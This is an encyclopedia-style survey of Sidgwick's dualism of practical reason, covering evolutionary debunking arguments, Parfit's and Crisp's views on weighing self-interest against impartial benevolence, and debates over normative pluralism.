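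Hooker also doubts that the argument discredits all of common-sense morality. Most people think we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one, and evolution does not readily explain this. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that Rational Benevolence has the same implication, since it requires us to choose the larger benefit whoever receives it. To test common-sense partiality, Hooker would have to add a stranger who would benefit even more. Singer and de Lazari-Radek suggest that if we still wanted to help the old relative, this might be because we learned morality from our parents and other elders, who had an interest in teaching us to put them first.

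### Where does benevolence come from?

Crisp thinks that if evolution discredits egoism, it discredits benevolence too. He argues that we would expect natural selection to produce some concern for others as well as for ourselves, and that equal concern for everyone extends our concern for others just as egoism extends our concern for ourselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that our ancestors lived mostly in groups of no more than about 200 people, so natural selection would favour concern for relatives, for people who cooperate with us and for members of the group, but not for strangers from whom we can expect nothing.

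This shows that equal concern is unlikely to have been useful to our ancestors, but it may still be a by-product of something that was. People feel protective towards kittens, presumably because humans evolved to respond to babies. Sympathy for strangers could have a similar origin. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that sympathy is usually strongest for those closest to us, so people must have reasoned from it to the idea that everyone's good matters equally. That seems plausible, but an egoist may also have reasoned from ordinary self-concern to a general principle. If evolved feelings are an unreliable starting point, reasoning consistently from them does not make either conclusion reliable.

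The belief could also have come from a source unrelated to evolution. Hooker mentions the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent God, which might have spread belief in equal concern whether or not it is true. He notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer allow for such possibilities. They propose only that when two widely shared intuitions conflict, we should prefer the one we cannot trace to an unreliable source. They do not infer that benevolence is true just because evolution fails to explain it.

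They also appeal to agreement among careful thinkers, including those in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a paper that shares its title with theirs, answers that the principles of these traditions depend mostly on people's roles or on reciprocity, and differ greatly from the utilitarian's impersonal concern for everyone. An egoist could also cite these traditions, since they widely treat some self-love as reasonable or even required.

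Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, considers another origin for moral judgements. He draws on Jonathan Haidt's theory that they usually begin with an emotional reaction, for which people find reasons afterwards. Andes notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Haidt's work to discredit common judgements about incest, but do not discuss what his theory implies about benevolence. Someone who feels distress at a stranger's suffering, and then explains it with a principle of equal concern, may be wrong to think that reason led him to the principle. Haidt's theory does not show that Sidgwick reached his axiom this way, but Sidgwick could not have ruled it out by introspection.

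### Does a belief's origin matter?

Kahane stresses that debunking a belief does not show that it is false. If members of a cult learn that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them, he may still be admirable, but they no longer have any reason to think so. So de Lazari-Radek and Singer can show at most that we have no good reason to believe in egoism.

Some philosophers deny that they can show even this. Parfit thought that we could not go on trusting a belief if we discovered that hypnosis had caused it. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) takes the opposite view, that the cause of a moral belief has no significance in itself. Whether we should trust the belief depends on whether it is credible on its own or has some other justification.

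Crisp defends egoism in a similar way. Our ancestors may have developed arithmetic because they needed to share out food, but this does not make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that arithmetic would not have helped people to survive unless it had given true answers. Someone who counts seven wolves entering a cave and five coming out is in danger if they conclude that it is empty. Moral beliefs, by contrast, can help people survive whether or not they are true.

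If I learn that a hypnotist made me believe that 7 + 5 = 12, I can check the sum by counting. But I can check a first principle of ethics only by considering whether it still seems true, and the hypnotist may have affected how it seems to me. The origin of an intuition therefore matters more when we can't test the intuition independently, and Sidgwick admitted that we have no independent test for his axioms.

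Andes thinks that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot consistently use the evolutionary origins of egoism and utilitarianism to choose between them, because they accept Sidgwick's view that we know first principles by intuition. On this view, Andes argues, debunking arguments discredit either both principles or neither, so they are irrelevant to the dualism and Sidgwick's problem remains.

This does not follow if self-evidence comes in degrees, or if something that seems self-evident may turn out not to be. Sidgwick designed his test of reflection to catch such mistakes, such as taking the rules of politeness to be self-evident. In the same way, someone might trust the egoist's principle less after learning why people tend to favour themselves. Whether they should then trust benevolence more depends on how different its origins are. The origins probably do differ, but if benevolence is partly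 a by-product of sympathy or religion, they differ less than the argument requires.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek now make the more modest claim that benevolence is *less likely* than egoism to have an explanation unconnected with its truth. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive, and they report that Parfit also thinks it has some force but is not decisive. In *Conflicting Reasons* (2016), Parfit still holds that self-interest often gives us sufficient reason to do what would make things go worse.

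### The badness of pain

Sidgwick relied on hedonism to give Rational Benevolence its content. Kahane argues that if evolution explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad. He quotes Street's remark about "the reproductive prospects of a creature who relished" the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would have left few descendants, whether or not pain is really bad.

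By step 1, the belief that pain is bad loses its support too. Benevolence would survive as the principle that *if* anything is good for people, we should promote it impartially. Bloggs would have no reason to give Jones the medicine, because he would have no reason to think that relieving Jones's pain was good for Jones. Some ideas of a good life, such as solitary contemplation or celibate communion with God, might be harder to explain by evolution, but Sidgwick and Singer would hardly want a utilitarianism that promoted these and ignored suffering. Kahane says that the Cosmos of Duty would be "utterly empty" rather than the chaos Sidgwick feared.

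De Lazari-Radek and Singer saw the problem and replied that if evolution can explain belief in every theory of what is good for people, we cannot prefer one theory on the ground that it alone escapes such an explanation, but one of them may still be true. Kahane answers that this misses the point. If members of a cult disagree about why their leader is great, and then learn that all their opinions come from brainwashing, they should not simply resume the argument.

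De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cannot easily deny that evolution explains why we think pain is bad. A tendency to protect one's own good would have helped people survive only if they had some idea of what that good was, such as avoiding pain and injury. So their explanation of egoism assumes that evolution produced both the belief in egoism and the belief that pain is bad.

One possible defence of the belief that pain is bad is that reason independently confirms it, but an egoist says the same about his principle. Knut Skarsaune has proposed another defence, that if pain really is bad, creatures that evolved to avoid it also came to believe something true. This assumes that pain is bad. If we may rely on a strong conviction in this way, a mother may rely on her conviction that she has special reason to help her own child, and add that evolution happened to lead her to the truth.

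A more promising reply is that we know pain is bad because we feel it. Bloggs's own pain would then give him evidence that pain is bad, but not that his pain matters more than Jones's. If so, the evolutionary argument could discredit partiality without discrediting the belief that pain is bad. Kahane objects that feeling pain may be different from perceiving that it is bad. Sidgwick himself, on a common reading, did not think that pleasures and pains owe their value to a special quality of feeling. An egoist could also say that Bloggs's experience shows only that his pain is bad *for him*. The reply may still be right, but a defender of Sidgwick would have to establish separately the theory of pain it depends on.

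Kahane concludes that utilitarians should stop using evolutionary arguments against their opponents. If the arguments succeed, they also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. If utilitarians can defend that belief against them, partialists can defend their own views too.

### Crisp's change of mind

Crisp defended a version of the dualism in 2006, but by 2025 he had come to doubt that self-interest is rational. He still thinks egoism can resist the evolutionary argument at least as well as benevolence can. His doubts come from comparing weaker forms of the two principles, which hold only other things being equal.

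He first imagines choosing between two acts that cause the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the one that produces more. He then imagines choosing between an outcome in which he does better and another innocent person does worse, and one in which their positions are reversed. Here he is more inclined to explain away the thought that he has a reason to favour himself. Unlike the first choice, which depends on how much value there is, this one depends on who receives it, and that seems to him a less secure basis for a rational judgement.

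Crisp imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants of one are willing to sacrifice value for no reason, while those of the other are entirely unselfish and will give up their own good for others. He doubts the first group's rationality more than the second's.

Many people will agree, and if they are right, Sidgwick was wrong to think it irrational to give up any happiness without compensation. But even if the unselfish people are rational, it might not be irrational for them to favour themselves. So the example counts more clearly against a requirement to put oneself first than against a permission to do so.

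Crisp also thinks that egoism depends more than utilitarianism on the common-sense view of personal identity. He now takes more seriously the Buddhist idea that there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self. A utilitarian could still say that the world would be better if these moments were happier, but an egoist would find it harder to say whose good he should promote.

Even so, Crisp thinks he should suspend judgement about whether utilitarianism is true, because philosophers he has no reason to think less competent than himself disagree with him. His own view will still seem true to him. Sidgwick's fourth test for an axiom calls for similar neutrality. Crisp suggests that moral philosophers might pause the dispute between utilitarianism and its rivals while they study how morality evolved, how we could know moral truths and why people disagree about them.

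## Views that keep both kinds of reason

Bloggs has a reason to use the medicine to relieve his own pain and a reason to use it to relieve Jones's much worse pain. These reasons produce a contradiction only if each must always be decisive. Many philosophers who take Sidgwick's problem seriously drop that assumption, and so reject the first two of the four claims behind the dualism. They then have to explain how the two kinds of reason compare, or why nobody can compare them.

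### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

A reason that requires an act makes it irrational not to do it, unless something else counts strongly enough against the act, while a reason that only permits an act makes it rational to do but not irrational to skip. If my hand is on a hot stove and I gain nothing by leaving it there, the pain requires me to move it. If a stranger needs a kidney, his need makes it rational for me to give him one of mine, but few people would call me irrational for keeping both.

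Kurt Baier distinguished two forms of rational egoism. On the strong form, it is always rational to aim at one's own greatest good and never rational not to. On the weak form, this is always rational, but it may also be rational to aim at something else. Sidgwick's conviction that uncompensated sacrifice is irrational belongs to the strong form. Someone who holds only the weak form can add, without contradiction, that it is always rational to aim at the general good, so it would be rational for Bloggs either to keep the medicine or to give it away. But this view is much too lenient, since it would also be rational for him to let a thousand strangers die to keep his shoes dry.

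Some philosophers doubt that a reason can permit an act without requiring it. Sachs's doctoral thesis starts from the intuitive view that we must always act on our strongest reason or combination of reasons, so any kind of reason can create a requirement. Jonathan Dancy and Joshua Gert have challenged this view. If they are right, the stranger's need may fully justify giving up a kidney without being the sort of reason that makes refusal irrational. Otherwise, I may choose whether to give the kidney only when neither the stranger's need nor my own interest is the stronger reason.

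### Parfit's claim about sufficient reasons

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit considers cases in which one act would be impartially better and another would be better for ourselves or for people close to us. He claims that we often have sufficient reason to do either, and he took Sidgwick to believe that we *always* do. Crisp and Phillips reject this reading of Sidgwick, and Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, finds their case convincing.

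In his lectures *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), Parfit imagines that you and a stranger called Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either your leg or Black's life. He thinks you could rationally choose either. You could choose your leg because keeping it would be much better for you, or Black's life because she has far more to lose and you could rationally regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours. But if Black is young and can expect a good life, Parfit thinks she could not rationally choose to die so that you can keep your leg. On his view, other people's good can make a sacrifice rational, but only if they gain enough from it.

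According to Parfit, Sidgwick believed that there are no truths about the relative strength of impartial and self-interested reasons when they conflict. Parfit thought that there are such truths but that they are imprecise. Suppose rescuers could save either your leg or Black's life. If you had exactly equal reasons to choose each, any small addition to one side would decide which you should choose. But if the rescuers could save Black's watch as well as her life, you could presumably still choose your leg. So the reasons were not exactly equal but only roughly comparable, as a good poet and a good novelist are. Rough comparisons are enough when the reasons differ greatly in strength, and Parfit held that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones.

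Parfit read Sidgwick as arguing that we could compare the two kinds of reason only from a third, neutral point of view, and that there is none. He replied that we can compare them from our own point of view. Hambly broadly agrees and explains why using the example of a benefit that could go to either of two people, A and B. If I am A, I have a reason to give it to A that I would not have if both were strangers. Thinking about the case impartially and then personally helps me notice different reasons, but it does not create them. Once I have noticed them, I can ask which are stronger. This removes one obstacle to comparing them, though it does not show that the question has an answer.

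Smith argues in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason* that Parfit's own theory of reasons strongly supports a dualism. Parfit held that our reasons depend on what is valuable, not on what we would desire if we were fully informed and rational. This may cause trouble because, if "good for me" and "impartially good" are different kinds of value, something must determine how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. A theory based on desires can refer to how much a fully informed person would want each, whereas Parfit had to say that some comparisons are simply true.

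### Crisp's two sources and Phillips's two duties

Crisp calls his position the dual-source view, because he thinks my own well-being and other people's well-being give me separate reasons to act. Crisp (2006), in *Reasons and the Good*, concludes that we can give some priority to our own good, though not an overriding one. Crisp (1996) had already defended a similar view in *The dualism of practical reason*, which responds to Shelly Kagan's book *The Limits of Morality*. He agrees with Kagan that there is a reason to promote the good impartially, but thinks Kagan underestimates the competing reasons to promote one's own good.

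Crisp also holds that only well-being gives us ultimate reasons and that none of these are moral reasons, as Heathwood explains in a review of *Reasons and the Good*. In the 1996 paper he recommends avoiding talk of moral requirements altogether. On his view, Bloggs has to choose between his own pain and Jones's, not between morality and self-interest.

Parfit allowed us to favour people close to us, but Crisp does not. On Crisp's view, oddly, a mother may spare herself some pain instead of sparing a stranger slightly more, but she may not do the same for her daughter, although she would gladly suffer the pain in her daughter's place. Crisp could answer that only her own pain is *hers*, and that her love for her daughter also gives her self-interested reasons to help. Many parents will think this misdescribes why they care about their children.

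Phillips reaches a similar view starting from Sidgwick. He thinks we have special but not exclusive reason to care about ourselves, so he recommends treating the dualism as a conflict between a duty to promote universal good and a duty to promote one's own, both of which hold only other things being equal. In an earlier article he had suggested that Sidgwick may have thought both duties bind us fully until they conflict, at which point it is indeterminate what we ought to do. Skorupski (2001), in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, finds this unattractive. If I ought to do something because it is best for me, it is still best for me when it is bad for others, so it is unclear why the obligation should lapse. Duties that hold other things being equal, as Ross understood them, avoid this problem because an outweighed duty still counts for something.

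### Small costs and large ones

In another version of Crisp's two-door case, slightly adapted by Hambly, I will feel a minor twinge in my leg if I go through Door A. If I go through Door B, I will feel nothing, but a stranger out of sight will get an extremely painful shock. A rational egoist has to choose B. Parfit, Crisp and Phillips can all say that I should choose A, because my reason to avoid a twinge is far weaker than my reason to spare the stranger the shock.

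If we reverse the sizes, so that Door A would give me the terrible shock and Door B would give the stranger the twinge, there is no conflict, since B is better both for me and on the whole. For a utilitarian and an egoist to disagree, other people must still gain more than I lose, even if only slightly more. Suppose that losing a leg would reduce my happiness by 100 units but give 101 strangers 1 unit each. Sidgwick's standard requires me to lose the leg, although total happiness would rise by only 1 unit.

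The table compares two simple ways of favouring oneself, using three as an illustrative figure. The first gives my own happiness exactly three times the weight of a stranger's, which is Edgeworth's fraction of one third. The second lets me give my own happiness any weight from one to three times a stranger's.

| I lose | Others gain | Utilitarian | Egoist | Weight of exactly 3 | Any weight from 1 to 3 |
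|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Help | Refuse | Help | Help |
| 6 | 20 | Help | Refuse | Help | Help |
| 6 | 9 | Help | Refuse | Refuse | Either |
| 100 | 101 | Help | Refuse | Refuse | Either |
| 10 | 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Both ways of favouring oneself let me keep my leg, but they differ about someone who chooses to lose hers. She makes a mistake if the weight is fixed at three, but not if it can fall anywhere in the range. Parfit's remarks about Black fit the range better, because he thought you could rationally treat a stranger's well-being as mattering as much as your own. Crisp's claim that we *can* give ourselves priority also sounds like a permission. Phillips's two duties, like Ross's, leave the matter to judgement, so each case may have a single right answer that no formula supplies.

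Even if I may rationally keep my leg, doing so may not be morally right. Parfit accepted that we sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly, but he thought that morality would be undermined if we often had *decisive* reasons to do so. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, uses this worry to challenge a moral theory that Parfit thought we had strong reasons to accept. On this theory, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. Suppose we could prevent a climate disaster if nearly everyone made large sacrifices, but nobody else is going to, and mine will make no difference. The best code would require my sacrifice, because the results would be excellent if everyone followed it. Yet I seem to lack sufficient reason to make it.

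### Arbitrary weights and blurred edges

A critic can ask why my happiness should count three times as much as a stranger's, instead of twice or thirty times. Utilitarians and egoists do not face this question, because counting everyone equally or counting only oneself requires no special figure. A defender of the middle view can reply that we make rough comparisons all the time. Sidgwick compared pleasures without supposing that he could measure them exactly, and nobody can state how serious an emergency must be before it justifies breaking a promise. This is a fair reply to the demand for an exact number, but it does not explain why the weight should be closer to two than to thirty. People's intuitions about cases may largely reflect how generous they are.

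A vague range also leaves some of the original conflict in place. Suppose Bloggs can give up 6 units to bring Jones 9, and Jones's gain is then raised one unit at a time to 20. Bloggs may rationally refuse when the gain is 9 but not when it is 20. Somewhere in between, he will not know whether refusing is still rational, and he cannot use the theory to find out. Still, this is a much smaller problem than Sidgwick's, which arose whenever duty and self-interest diverged.

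Permitting either choice also permits strange combinations. Bloggs might give up 6 units today so that Jones gains 7, then refuse tomorrow to give up 6 so that Jones gains 9. If he had refused today and helped tomorrow, he would have lost the same amount and Jones would have gained 2 units more. Someone who accepts the range can say that Bloggs should have planned the two choices together if he foresaw both. But then whether an act is rational depends on what else he is going to do, and can't be settled simply by appealing to sufficient reasons.

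### Does a compromise answer the sceptic?

Hills denies that utilitarianism with an egoist bias, which gives my own happiness extra weight, solves Sidgwick's problem. She says I may sometimes think it reasonable to promote *only* my own happiness, and at other times *only* the general happiness. No single theory can capture both thoughts. The biased theory contradicts both, because it requires me to give weight to strangers' happiness even when I think only mine counts, and to favour my own even when I think everyone's counts equally.

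She also thinks a compromise does nothing to persuade someone who rejects morality. Hills calls people irrational if they act against reasons they acknowledge, and unreasonable if they fail to act on the strongest reasons that apply to them, whether or not they acknowledge those reasons. An egoist who goes through Door B acknowledges no reason to spare the stranger, so he is not irrational. To show that he is unreasonable, we would have to show that the stranger's pain gives him a reason, which he denies. He can ask why a stranger should count for a third as much as he does, just as he asked the utilitarian why a stranger should count equally. Hills thinks the same difficulty arises even if the moral theory is not utilitarian and the egoist is not a hedonist.

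Hills is right that a compromise gives the egoist no new reason to care about others. But Sidgwick held both convictions himself, and someone in his position can test them on cases. Most people who imagine the twinge and the shock will find they do not believe that only their own good counts, even if they were inclined to say so in the abstract. If they also find that they need not lose a leg for a net gain of 1 unit, a compromise may describe what they believe better than either extreme. It would then settle the conflict for them, but not for an egoist who considers the same cases and still chooses Door B.

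### Skorupski's one principle and many reasons

Skorupski agrees with Hills that a weighted compromise is not what Sidgwick had in mind. He thinks Sidgwick's two principles are more like two ways of seeing an ambiguous picture, which looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. Each seems to give the whole truth about what we have reason to do. But Skorupski concludes that Sidgwick was wrong to find exactly two such principles, because there is only one principle of pure practical reason and there are many principles of reasons for action in general.

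Skorupski's argument begins with feelings. He thinks that if we have reason to feel something, we have reason to do what that feeling characteristically disposes us to do. If someone does me a kindness, for example, I have reason to feel grateful, and therefore reason to thank him. If someone harms me, I may have reason to feel resentment, and therefore reason to demand an apology. We can know such truths only because we have the feelings ourselves. He uses "*pure* practical reason" to mean the ability to recognise reasons without relying on emotions in this way.

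Skorupski treats desire as one of the feelings that give us reasons to act. If I love chocolate cake, I have reason to want the slice on the tray, and so I have reason to get it. He thinks a person's good is whatever that person has reason to desire. Self-interest is therefore just one way that feelings give us reasons, and it has no special authority over the others. I may have more reason to thank a benefactor than to do what suits me best, or more reason to demand an apology than to accept an insult to keep the peace.

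According to Skorupski, the principle that we should promote everyone's good impartially is different because its impartiality doesn't come from any particular feeling. He attributes the principle to pure practical reason and thinks it settles what we have most reason to do whenever we can tell what it implies. His example is a soldier called Fred, who is defending a position against an evil enemy when a grenade lands among his comrades. Fred is most likely to survive if he runs away, and next most likely if he drops to the ground. But he throws himself on the grenade, because this will save the most people and help to stop the enemy. Running would have been wrong, though he had no duty to do more than drop to the ground. Skorupski thinks Fred was right that he had *most* reason to fall on the grenade, and that anyone who gives great weight to self-interest has to call this admirable man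 mistaken.

The dualism also has an odd result in this example. An egoist would have Fred run and a utilitarian would have him smother the grenade, so neither principle supports dropping to the ground, which is what most people would do. Parfit's view can allow this, and can also allow that Fred made no mistake in sacrificing himself if he had sufficient reason to do so. Fred was mistaken only if he thought he had *most* reason to do it. Skorupski supposes that Fred might have seen no point in his courage unless he believed this, but that seems doubtful. People often give up a great deal for something they think worthwhile without believing that it would have been a mistake to refuse.

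Skorupski's argument depends partly on how he defines pure practical reason. He admits that neither principle might qualify under a strict Kantian notion, because both refer to what people have reason to desire. He relaxes the notion to include the impartial principle but excludes the egoist's because, he says, we can explain it by feelings. He adds that impartiality always wins, but says he can speak only for himself. O'Neill replied that, for Sidgwick, the egoist and the utilitarian share the same practical reason and differ only in their view of the good.

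### Is there an overall verdict?

Parfit and Skorupski both assume that we can ask what Bloggs ought to do all things considered. This "ought" is based on both his moral reasons and his self-interested, or prudential, ones, and it has authority over any conclusion based on only one kind. Hambly calls it the "ought *simpliciter*", meaning "ought" without qualification. Normative pluralists think that Bloggs morally ought to give the medicine away and prudentially ought to keep it, but that there is no truth about what he ought to do *simpliciter*.

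Some pluralists think the idea of an overall "ought" is confused. Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl, who defends pluralism in *Normative Pluralism* (2022), thinks it is "coherent but empty", like the idea of a golden mountain. She begins with reasons instead of rules, because not every set of rules gives us genuine reasons. Medieval chivalry, for example, gives us no genuine reason to fight duels. She argues that moral and prudential reasons form two sets that cannot be ranked against each other.

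Sagdahl cites a passage in the third edition of the *Methods* for support. There Sidgwick traces the dualism to two ways of thinking about a human being, as an independent whole or as part of a larger one. Different things are reasonable for a person to desire in each case. Hambly objects that people can also think of themselves as members of a family, a nation or a species. Sagdahl must explain why these standpoints do not produce further sets of reasons that nobody can compare.

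Sagdahl tentatively borrows an answer from Brink, who explored whether Kant was committed to something like Sidgwick's dualism. Kant thought that moral requirements apply to us because we are rational agents. But each of us is also a *particular* rational agent, so perhaps we are also required to promote our own agency. Hambly replies that Brink asserts this further requirement without showing that it follows. It also may not match prudence. A man in constant pain may benefit from ending his life, but he would not promote his own agency. The answer would also tie Sagdahl to a Kantian account of reasons, although she criticises Sidgwick's defence for depending too much on a particular view of morality and prudence.

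### Trivial gains against huge losses

The best-known argument against pluralism uses cases in which the stakes are very unequal. When I choose between a twinge for myself and agony for a stranger, it seems that I ought to accept the twinge all things considered, not just morally. Conversely, if a utilitarian tells me to lose a leg for a net gain of 1 unit, it seems plain that I may refuse, all things considered. If these verdicts are right, we can compare moral and prudential reasons at least sometimes.

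Sagdahl replies that the case of the twinge may not involve a real conflict. Someone willing to let a stranger suffer for so little would have vices that are likely to make his own life worse, so choosing Door A would also be prudent. Hambly points out that this reply depends on what makes a life go well and is less plausible if hedonism is true. Sidgwick could hardly have used it, since he was a hedonist who thought some thoroughly selfish people seem to be happy.

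Sagdahl also questions the intuition. For the conflict to be real, the person at the doors would need to feel no guilt, have no interest in love, respect or virtue, and run almost no risk of punishment. We can scarcely imagine being such a person, and we may be too outraged to judge the case fairly. Hambly answers that if this makes our judgement unreliable, our outrage could equally be distorting a judgement that Sagdahl needs, namely that the person has *sufficient* reason to choose Door A.

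Sagdahl says that morality lets us give priority to our own well-being, so it would not demand a great personal sacrifice for a trivial gain. Hambly doubts that morality always takes account of what the agent would lose. If Tom's greatest pleasure is secretly spying on Grace, and it gives his life meaning, he still has to stop. Sidgwick's own standard is a clearer counterexample to Sagdahl's claim, since it gives my own well-being no priority and does require me to sacrifice my leg.

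Pluralism seems to leave something out even where morality allows a choice. Suppose I can save either my leg or a stranger's umbrella, and morality permits both. Sagdahl can say that I may save my leg, because neither standard forbids it. Hambly thinks that I clearly ought to save my leg and that choosing the umbrella would be a serious mistake. A pluralist will agree that it would be a *prudential* mistake, but she cannot call it a mistake overall.

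Hambly also discusses Spencer Case's argument about choices in which one option does as well as possible by both standards. The figures below are one possible illustration of the argument, ignoring Sidgwick's tie-breaking rule.

| Option | My happiness | Others' happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A utilitarian has no reason to prefer option 3 to option 1, and an egoist has no reason to prefer it to option 2. Yet option 3 is obviously the one to choose. Sagdahl answers that morality and prudence are so entangled that both would favour option 3 in practice. This again depends on her view of well-being. A better answer might be that option 3 is the only one that both standards permit. But she would still have to explain why satisfying both matters if no "ought" takes both into account.

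Hambly suggests that someone could accept that the two kinds of reason are incomparable and still keep an overall "ought". A hungry donkey between two equally good bales of hay ought to eat one of them, even though there is no particular bale it ought to eat. Similarly, Bloggs ought to give the medicine to Jones or take it himself, not let it spoil. This view gives Bloggs more guidance than Sagdahl's does, but it does not help with the two doors. If the reasons are incomparable, then I ought to go through A or B, and I make no overall mistake if I leave a stranger in agony to spare myself a twinge.
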